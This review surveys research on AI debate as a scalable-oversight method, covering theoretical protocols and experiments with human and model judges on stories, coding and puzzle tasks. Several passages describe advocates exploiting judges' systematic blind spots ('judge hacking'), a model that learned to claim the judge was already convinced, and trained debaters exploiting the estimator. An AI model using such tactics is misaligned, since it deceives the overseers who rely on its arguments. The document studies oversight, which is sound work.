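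The cost is that Bob can also cast doubt on good arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their parts. An honest Alice can therefore win only with an argument that is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

probability that the overall answer changes ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 studies on a drug support it. If 66 do, ρ is about 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most about a 4% chance of reversing the conclusion. If only 50 do, an error in any one of them could reverse it, so ρ is 50 and the same 1% gives up to a 50% chance. The protocol rejects arguments of this second kind even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated arguments.

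The guarantees differ for Alice and Bob. An honest Alice can win if she can answer every subclaim that might arise and her argument is stable. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice even when the argument is unstable, but he needs more computing power than she does, by a factor that includes 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that term is about a billion, so each round must have only a few.

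Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, at the game's equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The proof assumes that each of the two conditions on Alice's arguments fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d sets the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, guaranteeing 95% accuracy means each condition can fail on only about one question in 25,600, which is a demanding requirement for arguments in ordinary language. A July 2026 revision changed the theorem to correct an error caused by an earlier version's definition of stability.

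Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) strengthen the result with a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into subclaims. Bob then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random using suitable probabilities. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, when in fact most don't. At least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one without knowing which they are.

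If this happens at each of three levels, Bob catches Alice in about one debate in 64. After 191 debates he has a 95% chance of having caught her at least once, whereas checking everything would mean examining 970,299 subclaims at the lowest level. Honesty is now each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's, and his guarantee holds only on average across questions. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better for these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Their protocol still needs arguments that are not too sensitive, so it cannot settle close calls like 50 papers out of 99.

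An equilibrium in which honesty wins is useful only if training reaches it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models on prover-estimator debate and report that the models learned to exploit the estimator or fell into uninformative play. This shows that proving such an equilibrium exists doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, though the models had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

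### How little the judge has to read

If human time is the scarce resource, a debate should be measured by how much of it a person has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must read from the question and the transcript to be sure of the right verdict.

They consider a calculation made up of simple operations, or gates, that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every gate, and Bob either accepts them all or gives the location of one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's location, then the disputed result and its two inputs, so for a calculation with s gates

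bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The judge reads at most 13 bits for a circuit with 1,024 gates and at most 23 bits for one with about a million gates, even though Alice writes about a thousand times as much for the larger circuit.

The same method works on the judge's own procedure. Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken, Bob points to a wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge can't read substantially fewer bits than this.

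The result assumes advocates with unlimited computing power, so it does not help with the obfuscation problem. It also assumes a judge who never misreads a bit, which is a strong assumption when 13 bits decide the whole case.

### Errors that an advocate can aim at

Suppose the judge of the shop's accounts makes random mistakes on 1% of entries. The side that is right then wins 99% of the time. If the shop asks the judge three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 0.03%.

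Now suppose that 1% of the entries cancel an earlier refund, and that the judge always misreads these but never makes any other mistake. The average error rate is the same. About ten of the 1,024 entries are of this kind, and Alice puts her false £100 in one of them. Bob finds it, and the ten halvings lead to it because it is the only wrong entry in the accounts. The judge sees nothing wrong with it and rules for Alice. She can do this every time, and asking the judge again doesn't help.

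A dishonest Bob can exploit the same weakness when Alice is right. He can reach any of the 1,024 entries by choosing the left or right half ten times, so he picks a correct refund cancellation that the judge will reject. Testing this judge on ordinary entries would show 99% accuracy and miss the problem, because in a debate the advocates choose which entry it rules on.

The digit experiment produced a similar pattern. With random pixels, the classifier's mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. In debates, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, such as claiming that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because advocates could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest side couldn't point to the black gap that would have ruled out an 8.

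Human judges might tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They might also tend to side with the latest speaker, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* discusses. A judge who sides with the latest speaker can be very confident after every speech and still change their mind after the next one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* argues more generally that systematic flaws in human judgement can favour strategies that exploit them, in which case winning is no longer good evidence of being right.

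Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call this judge hacking in a 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. They argue, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, that what matters is how the judge does on the worst claim an adversary can steer the debate to, rather than on an average one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this danger in practice in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where a model trained without an opponent learned to write that the judge was already convinced.

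A jury is an obvious remedy, and Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes in 2018. Voudouris and colleagues warn that voting won't correct a bias the jurors share, however many jurors there are. For example, if all the jurors misread refund cancellations, a hundred of them will make the same mistake as one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that copies of one model make strongly correlated errors, so a jury made of such copies runs this risk. Voudouris and colleagues leave open how a jury should use its members' confidence, how diverse it should be, whether its members should deliberate, and whether it should include both people and models.

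The honest advocate could help by warning the judge about the judge's own bias. Irving and colleagues expect strong advocates to try to influence such biases, and say that this improves verdicts only if a bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. They also suggest that knowing which questions the judge can't handle may be enough. A shop that knew about the refund cancellations could send those entries to an accountant, but an advocate that has thousands of debates in front of the same judge may well find the weakness first.

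## Does debate help when the advocates hold evidence the judge cannot see?

Debate helps when the judge has no other way to see the evidence, but most of the gain seems to come from the evidence the advocates pass on rather than from their arguments about it.

In the standard experiment, both advocates read a story, usually of 5,000 words or more, and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge cannot read the story and sees only the question, the two answers, the speeches and any quotations the advocates choose to show. Most researchers use the science-fiction stories in QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. General knowledge is little help with an obscure made-up story, so the judge depends on the advocates. Researchers can also let a comparison group of judges read the story, to measure how much accuracy judges lose without it.

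### Two studies that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They could open the story in that time but couldn't read much of it.

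The judges answered some questions with only the story, some with the story and quotations, and the rest with the story, quotations and arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations, so adding the arguments didn't help. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Those who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no difference.

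Writers who work independently can't point out mistakes in each other's arguments, so the same team added a rebuttal to each argument in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). One question asks what an alien ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters want the passengers undamaged, which fits either answer. The rebuttal to the wrong answer added a line in which the masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

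Even with rebuttals like this, the arguments didn't help. The 16 judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% with opening arguments added, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The drop was not statistically significant. When Parrish and colleagues gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the arguments had no effect. Weak writing doesn't obviously explain this, since the arguments that two readers rated for quality averaged above 7 out of 10. But the judges could search the story themselves, which may have left the advocates with less to add.

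### Hiding the whole story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael and colleagues, the judges could not read the story. The 19 participants, who took turns as advocates and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. An advocate could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be verified quotation. The judge decided when to stop and lost points for every extra round.

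Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful answer marked as correct. No separate group of judges answered without help, but in 91% of debates the judge began with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer, so unaided accuracy would probably have been close to 50%.

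The judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate, even though they saw more of the story. Consultants revealed 5.8% of it on average, compared with 3.5% for the two advocates in a debate, so the amount of text can't explain why the judges did better in debate. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. A consultant with the wrong answer can quote a great deal and still leave out the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could quote. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge couldn't get that evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

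Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advocates. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 showed judges less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Consultancy's main weakness is that no opponent exposes persuasive arguments for wrong answers, so it looks safer than it is when the consultant makes those arguments poorly.

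The comparison between human debate and human consultancy also has a weakness, because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. They ran partial checks but couldn't fully separate the effect of the format from the effect of who took part and when.

### Choosing the most persuasive speech

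A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, models succeeded where GPT-4 had failed. The paper uses the same kind of story and verified quotation, with GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate in the main tests. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges, while consultancy reached only 54% and 78%.

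A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5% accuracy, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between knowing nothing about the story and reading all of it. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from the same 47 questions and 21 judges, but the 60% accuracy for people without help comes from a separate experiment on 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate.

The advocates improved partly through best-of-N selection. For each speech, the model wrote 16 versions, and a second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Like the judge, this second model had no access to the story, so it couldn't select for truth. The method substitutes for training a model to win debates, which would take more computation.

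Khan and colleagues found that, across a range of advocates, the judge in a debate was more accurate when the advocates were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. In consultancy, it helped the wrong answer more, and the verdicts got worse. The researchers suspect that their models, which developers had already trained to be honest, argued well for true answers from the start and had more room to improve at defending false ones.

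The 54% for consultancy also reflects an unusually trusting judge. In a 2024 talk, Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, pointed out that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Suppose it believed a share a of the consultants who were right and a share b of those who were wrong. Half of them were right, so

accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2

An accuracy of 54% and an average belief of 90% imply that the judge accepted about 94% of correct answers and 86% of wrong ones. Almost any format that made it more sceptical would therefore have beaten consultancy. A calibrated judge is a fairer test. Michael reports that when his team trained one for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debate still became more accurate with stronger advocates.

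### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

All of these results come from questions about stories. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three have a hidden text:

- the QuALITY stories
- yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ)
- very hard science questions for which only the advocates see an expert's explanation (GPQA-extractive)

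Five of the datasets have no hidden text. They cover general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), formal logic (PrOntoQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and the same hard science questions without the explanation (GPQA). The ninth, MMMU, uses college-level questions with images that both the advocates and the judge can see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played both advocates in three-round debates, choosing the most persuasive of four versions of each speech. Four models of different strength took turns as judge. Debate beat a randomly assigned consultant on all three types of task. The comparison with direct judging was less favourable:

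| Judge | Hidden text: debate compared with direct judging | No hidden text: debate compared with direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

In the middle column, direct judging means the judge answers without the text. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct judging did not differ clearly (p = 0.11).

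Kenton, Siegel and colleagues think Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the same model as the advocates, so without a hidden text the advocates could offer it nothing new. The most informative cases are therefore GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, for which the benefit without a hidden text was small or absent. These models are now old, and Elasky and colleagues have since tested newer ones on problems that the judge can see in full.

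In the tasks where debate hid a text from the judge, every judge did best when it could read the text itself. Even Gemma 7B did better with the article than with a debate about it between two stronger models. A shop whose judge could read the courier's whole file should therefore let it, and use debate only for files that are too long, too technical or too confidential to hand over.

The same experiments include open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own side. On the hidden-text tasks it chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have matched that accuracy. Judges were more accurate with this consultant than in a debate where one advocate chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. But they believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the model chose the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in debate, though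 they also rejected somewhat more right answers. Open consultancy may therefore suit people whose model is usually reliable, but training on verdicts like these would reinforce the model's mistakes.

### Better evidence or better scrutiny?

Debate could help a judge who can't see the text if the advocates find the relevant lines in a long story or expose faults in each other's reasoning. Only exposing faults would help a judge much if the judge already had all the evidence.

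In the most direct test, reported in an appendix, Khan and colleagues gave a model judge the quotations alone, the arguments alone, or both. The judge was most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with the arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because free text gave the advocate with the wrong answer more room to persuade. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues take this to suggest that verified quotations contribute more to accuracy on QuALITY than argument does. The result also fits the 2022 studies, where quotations helped people and arguments didn't. In Khan and colleagues' feedback survey, 81% of the human judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations.

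Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three on any type of task. In the story debates of Khan and colleagues, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and a weak judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became markedly less accurate after the second. Extra rounds should help if rebuttals account for much of debate's benefit, because advocates who speak simultaneously cannot reply to each other in the first round.

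Rebuttals can also fail because the judge doesn't use them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read 12 logic debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own logic. The advocate with the right answer had often found the flaw in the other side's case, but the judge overlooked it. People may make better use of replies. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates judged wrongly, the judge had stopped after one round, before either advocate could answer the other.

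Still, the opponent matters even if the rebuttals don't. Judges were less accurate with consultants than with opposing advocates, even though consultants revealed more of the story. The advantage came from having someone with a reason to look for the evidence the other side left out. That opponent scrutinizes the other side's case by bringing new facts to the judge. The same explanation fits most of the human judges' errors in Khan and colleagues' debates, where the right side's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the errors.

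Training against an opponent may also change which points an advocate raises. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, models trained for one-turn debates led to more accurate verdicts than models trained for double consultancy, although the two formats were identical during testing.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses the hidden-passage design, on the grounds that a judge without the text must rely on the quality of the arguments. The test with quotations alone counts against that reasoning wherever advocates can quote. But opposing advocates picked those quotations, so the test doesn't show that the shop could replace its advocates with a search engine. Showing that would require comparing the advocates' quotations with passages picked by a neutral search tool, which none of these studies appears to have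 done.

More recent work on what people and models already believe offers a similar explanation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. Its researchers call this explanation tentative because they didn't vary how much the judge could see.

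### When the judge can check only a few claims

Many disputes have no check as simple as exact-matching quotations, so the judge has to decide which few claims are worth checking. An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026 suggests that checking a few selected claims can be worse than checking none.

The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds, then generated 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a state's economy compared with its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, read the description and debated over three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. They debated each question three times, which gave 318 transcripts.

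The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It couldn't read the description. After reading the transcript, it could ask a fact-checker a fixed number of questions about whether the text supported a particular claim. The fact-checker, also Llama 3.3 70B, had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates won by the advocate with the wrong answer:

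| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

For the larger judge, two checks raised the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 30. This means that 24 or more of its 312 right verdicts became wrong, a harm rate of at least 7.7%. Rescuing all six of the original errors could not have made up for this.

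The experimenter read the debates that the judge got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes. In one, which accounted for about 60% of these cases for the 70B judge, the judge checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest advocate and the fact-checker rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the right reply was "not addressed". The fact-checker answered "no", and the honest advocate lost credibility over a minor detail.

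The second cause accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new errors. The judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest advocate, the fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge took this as support for the advocate's whole case. In a refund dispute over a cracked coffee machine, for example, the customer's advocate might correctly state that the parcel arrived on a Tuesday. The delivery day has no bearing on who cracked the machine, but confirming it could still make the advocate look reliable. With only one or two checks, a single misleading result can outweigh everything else in the transcript.

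A better fact-checker might remove much of the first problem, which the experimenter also thought could come from the set-up. The second problem depends more on the judge's reasoning and was already less common in the larger model. Both models predate 2025, and stronger models may choose their checks more carefully. The 8B judge also ran out of room for text when it tried to ask many questions.

The perfect score with twenty checks is weak evidence that more checking solves the problem, because it comes from only 39 debates. An advocate that won 5.3% of the time, the rate with five checks, would still have about a one in eight chance of winning none of the 39. At the 1.9% rate without any checks, it would win fewer than one on average.

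The low starting rate is hard to interpret. The 70B judge was right 98% of the time with no quotations and no way to verify anything, while the model judge in the story debates did worst under those conditions. The wrong answers about the fictional worlds may have been easier to reject than those in QuALITY, where Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong answer to each question. The experiment did not test judges without a debate, so it can't show how many questions a judge could get right from the answers alone.

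## Does debate help when the judge can already see the whole case?

Debate can help a judge that already sees the whole case, but apparently only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge uses what the critic finds. Otherwise the speeches make little difference or, at worst, persuade the judge to accept almost anything. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reported mixed results when nothing was hidden from the judge. Two 2026 studies, both from Palaestra Research, suggest different answers.

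### Two wrong solutions, both accepted

In the February study, Elasky and Nakasako let the advocates choose their own answers. In the two-proposer debates, two copies of a stronger model each wrote a solution to the same task, then argued over two rounds of simultaneous speeches. A weaker model from the same family judged them and could accept both solutions or reject both. In the one-proposer debates, a critic discussed a single solution with the model that wrote it. The pairs of stronger and weaker models were GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B. The tasks were Python exercises with automatic tests (BigCodeBench+) and ARC-AGI puzzles, which involve working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid.

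The 16 conditions combined two kinds of task, two model families, two formats and two ways of choosing speeches. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 conditions, tied with it in four and more accurate in one. In nearly every condition, judges that saw the solutions without speeches were at least as accurate as judges in debate or consultancy.

The two-proposer debates between GPT-5 models on the programming tasks show what went wrong:

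| What the judge reads | Wrong solutions it accepts (false positive rate) | Accuracy when both solutions are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The two solutions only | 30% | Not given |
| Solutions and consultancy speeches | 39% | 62% |
| Solutions and debate | 90% | 11% |

Double consultancy, the form of consultancy used here, changed only 4.6% of the verdicts the judge had reached from the solutions alone. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes were from right to wrong. So debate made about 16 in every 100 verdicts wrong and corrected about 5.

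Elasky and Nakasako observe that the judges lean towards calling both solutions correct. This fits the 90% rate better than their proposed explanation, that the judge sees two confident models answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. A judge that reasoned this way would accept only one solution from each pair, or about half of the solutions when both were wrong. Either way, being allowed to reject both solutions did not protect the judge from accepting wrong ones, and a judge forced to choose between them doesn't have that option.

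Overall accuracy can hide this failure, because both GPT-5 advocates were right in 82% of the programming rounds, and a judge that accepts everything gets all of those right.

Debate's only win came on the ARC-AGI puzzles, with one proposer and the GPT-5 models. Picking the best of four candidate speeches raised accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. The judge accepted fewer wrong solutions when the speeches were better. But in the one-proposer programming conditions, the same selection helped consultancy slightly more than debate.

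### Were the wrong solutions really wrong?

The group later gave a different explanation for the 90% figure, which Elasky and colleagues attribute to faulty tests and unclear instructions in BigCodeBench, the set of exercises BigCodeBench+ is based on. A model-assisted review flagged problems in 646 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks, and they eventually changed 768. The first clean-up, for the February study, had found 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions.

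The instructions for one task call for a series covering every day in a range and state that the first and last dates both count. The range from 1 to 10 January therefore contains ten days, but the test required nine. Both advocates wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them. Because the programs failed the test, the experiment recorded two false positives, even though the judge had read the instructions correctly.

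Errors like this could account for some of the 90%, but the same tests produced the 39% and the 30%. For such errors to explain the gap, debate would have to make the judge especially willing to accept programs that follow the instructions but fail a bad test. That could happen if advocates quote the instructions to each other, though nobody has shown that it did. At least three of debate's 11 losses also came on the ARC-AGI puzzles, where an answer counts as right only if every cell matches.

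The two accounts differ on whether the February experiments used the original exercises or a repaired set. Elasky and colleagues do not report rerunning the two-proposer debates on the corrected tasks, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the judge.

### One solution and one critic

In their next study, Elasky and colleagues kept only the proposer-critic format, with two rounds of speeches and a second copy of the proposer's model as critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems (CodeContests+) and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI.

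The table gives macro-F1 scores. The critic's decision to agree or disagree is treated as its verdict, and its score can be calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Advocates / judge | Task | Judge, answer only | Judge, after consultancy | Critic | Judge, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
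| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the top three pairings, though the gain in the Qwen3.5-122B pairing was 7 points when the judge got simpler instructions. Debate made no measurable difference in the bottom two pairings, but a gain smaller than about three to five points could have gone undetected with samples of that size.

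Debate improved on consultancy mainly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. The paper reports wrong acceptances as a share of all verdicts. Dividing that by the share of solutions that were wrong gives the false positive rate, which can be compared with the February figures. For the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, the rate was roughly 64% when the judge saw only the answer, 61% after consultancy and 33% after debate. In the February results, debate had raised the false positive rate from 30% to 90%.

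Opus 4.5 improved in a different way, by accepting more of the right solutions. When it saw only the answer, it was too reluctant to accept anything and rejected about a third of the right ones. After debate it rejected almost none of them. Debate did not make it stricter about wrong solutions than it was without speeches. It accepted roughly 41% of them when it saw only the answer, 47% after debate and 70% after consultancy. Whether debate seems to make a judge more sceptical or more trusting can therefore depend on the baseline.

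### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic has to classify solutions better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The table supports the condition on the critic. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic outscored the unaided judge by 12 to 20 points. In the other two, the small Qwen critic had almost no advantage over its judge, and the gpt-oss critic did worse than its judge. The more familiar idea that models check answers better than they produce them held in all five pairings, so it doesn't explain why debate helped in only three. Models that solved 60–74% of the tasks were right 76–91% of the time when checking solutions.

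To find out what the judges did with the critiques, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. After debate, the judges in the three successful pairings had done their own checking in 91–100% of correct verdicts. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 67% with the answer alone to 31% after debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 61% to 53%. No person checked Claude's labels, so the large drop for gpt-oss-20B is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

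In one programming task, a critique helped the judge find a bug. The program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. When the judge saw only the program, it reran the sample inputs and a trivial case, then accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself and tried three nodes with a total of three. The smallest total for three nodes is five, so the judge rejected the program for not refusing that input.

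In a gpt-oss debate, the critic also found a real error. The program should have printed 1 for input 0, but it printed 4. The critic named this input but misreported the output as 0. The judge then wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

### Checking or copying?

The evidence that successful judges check the critic's claims is weaker than these examples suggest. After debate, their scores were within about three points of the critic's, which could result from either careful checking or copying the critic.

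The June 2026 update of *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggests that the judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, so some of this drop would happen even without rubber stamping. Still, a judge can trace a program line by line and reach the conclusion the critic suggested.

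If the judge adds so little, a user could drop it and take the critic's stance as the verdict. In the three successful pairings, the critic's stance would score 0.86, 0.90 and 0.74, compared with 0.83, 0.91 and 0.77 for the judge. The judge matters more if the critic has a reason to mislead it. These experiments don't test that, because the critic was free to give its actual assessment.

The study also can't separate the effects of its two conditions, since both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two. Testing a much better critic with a judge that only summarises, or a careful judge with a critic no better than the judge, would help to separate them.

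### A stronger judge gains less

The researchers then changed the judge in the Qwen3.5-122B pairing and kept the speeches the same. They replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, so that proposer, critic and judge were all the same model. Separately, they removed instructions that told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own test. Debate's lead over consultancy, in points of macro-F1, shrank both times:

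| Judge | Original instructions | Simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scored between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four versions. Its lead shrank because the judge did better after consultancy, so part of the original 14-point lead came from instructions that had lowered the consultancy score.

The sceptical instructions seem to have encouraged the judge to invent faults. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly described how a program worked, but the judge ruled that it would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevents that. However, simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's score in every format, partly because the model more often returned verdicts that the software couldn't read.

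Adding one critique to the bare answer still raised the score by about five points when the judge was the 122B model. The critic was no more capable than the judge in that case, so the gain might come from a second reading of the same solution. An experimenter could test this by having the judge write its own critique first, or by taking the majority of several of its verdicts.

### Do the rebuttals matter?

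Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a shorter version in which the judge sees only the solution and the critic's stance and reasons. In the three successful pairings, the two versions gave the same verdict on 94–99% of tasks, and their scores did not differ measurably. With the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

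A single critique is also cheaper than a full debate. With the solutions already written, a debate between Gemini models cost about $0.49 per puzzle, compared with $0.13 for a critique. For the Opus models, the costs were $1.55 and $0.76. In preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions between rounds made no significant difference either.

Extra text from another consultant was no substitute for a critic who examined the solution being judged. With double consultancy on the programming tasks, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score hardly changed, and Qwen3-4B's fell by about six points.

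Rebuttals might still be useful in training. For example, a critic that expects a reply might learn to make fewer false accusations, and an experiment with fixed models can't detect that.

### The mathematics results

An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes mathematics problems with a single final answer as a poor test of debate, because the models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. This happened even on olympiad problems published only months before, so memorised answers were not an obvious explanation. In such cases, a critic can find a real mistake in the reasoning and still be wrong to reject the answer.

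The June update of *When does debate help a weak judge?* nevertheless adds three sets of olympiad-style problems, pooled here:

| Advocates / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

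The post counts the top two pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy by 15.5 and 6.4 points. But consultancy did worse than the answer alone in all three pairings. The researchers read the transcripts and found that consultancy led judges to agree with wrong answers much more often. Compared with the answer alone, debate gained about five points in the top pairing, made almost no difference for gpt-oss and lost five points in the weakest pairing.

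Debate beat answer-only judging by 15 to 19 points in three of the eight combinations of models and tasks, and by five points in a fourth. In the other four, the difference ranged from a one-point gain to a five-point loss, so saying that debate works in five of the eight would overstate these results.

### Why did the two studies disagree?

The obvious difference is that the later study dropped the two-proposer format because, the researchers say, advocates that earn credit only for their own answers have no reason to engage with each other. In the proposer-critic format, a critic that notices an error can say so, and the judge rules on only one solution.

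But the new format can't explain the whole reversal, because the February study had already tried a version of it with two proposers. In those eight comparisons, debate did significantly worse in six and showed no effect in two. Subtracting these from the study's totals leaves one-proposer debate with five losses, two ties and one win.

The judges may matter more, since the later successes all involved larger or newer models than the February study used. Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies, and debate did not improve its verdicts in either, even though the advocates were stronger the second time. This fits the view that a weak judge can't use a good critique, but one judge is little evidence, and the tasks and instructions also changed between the studies.

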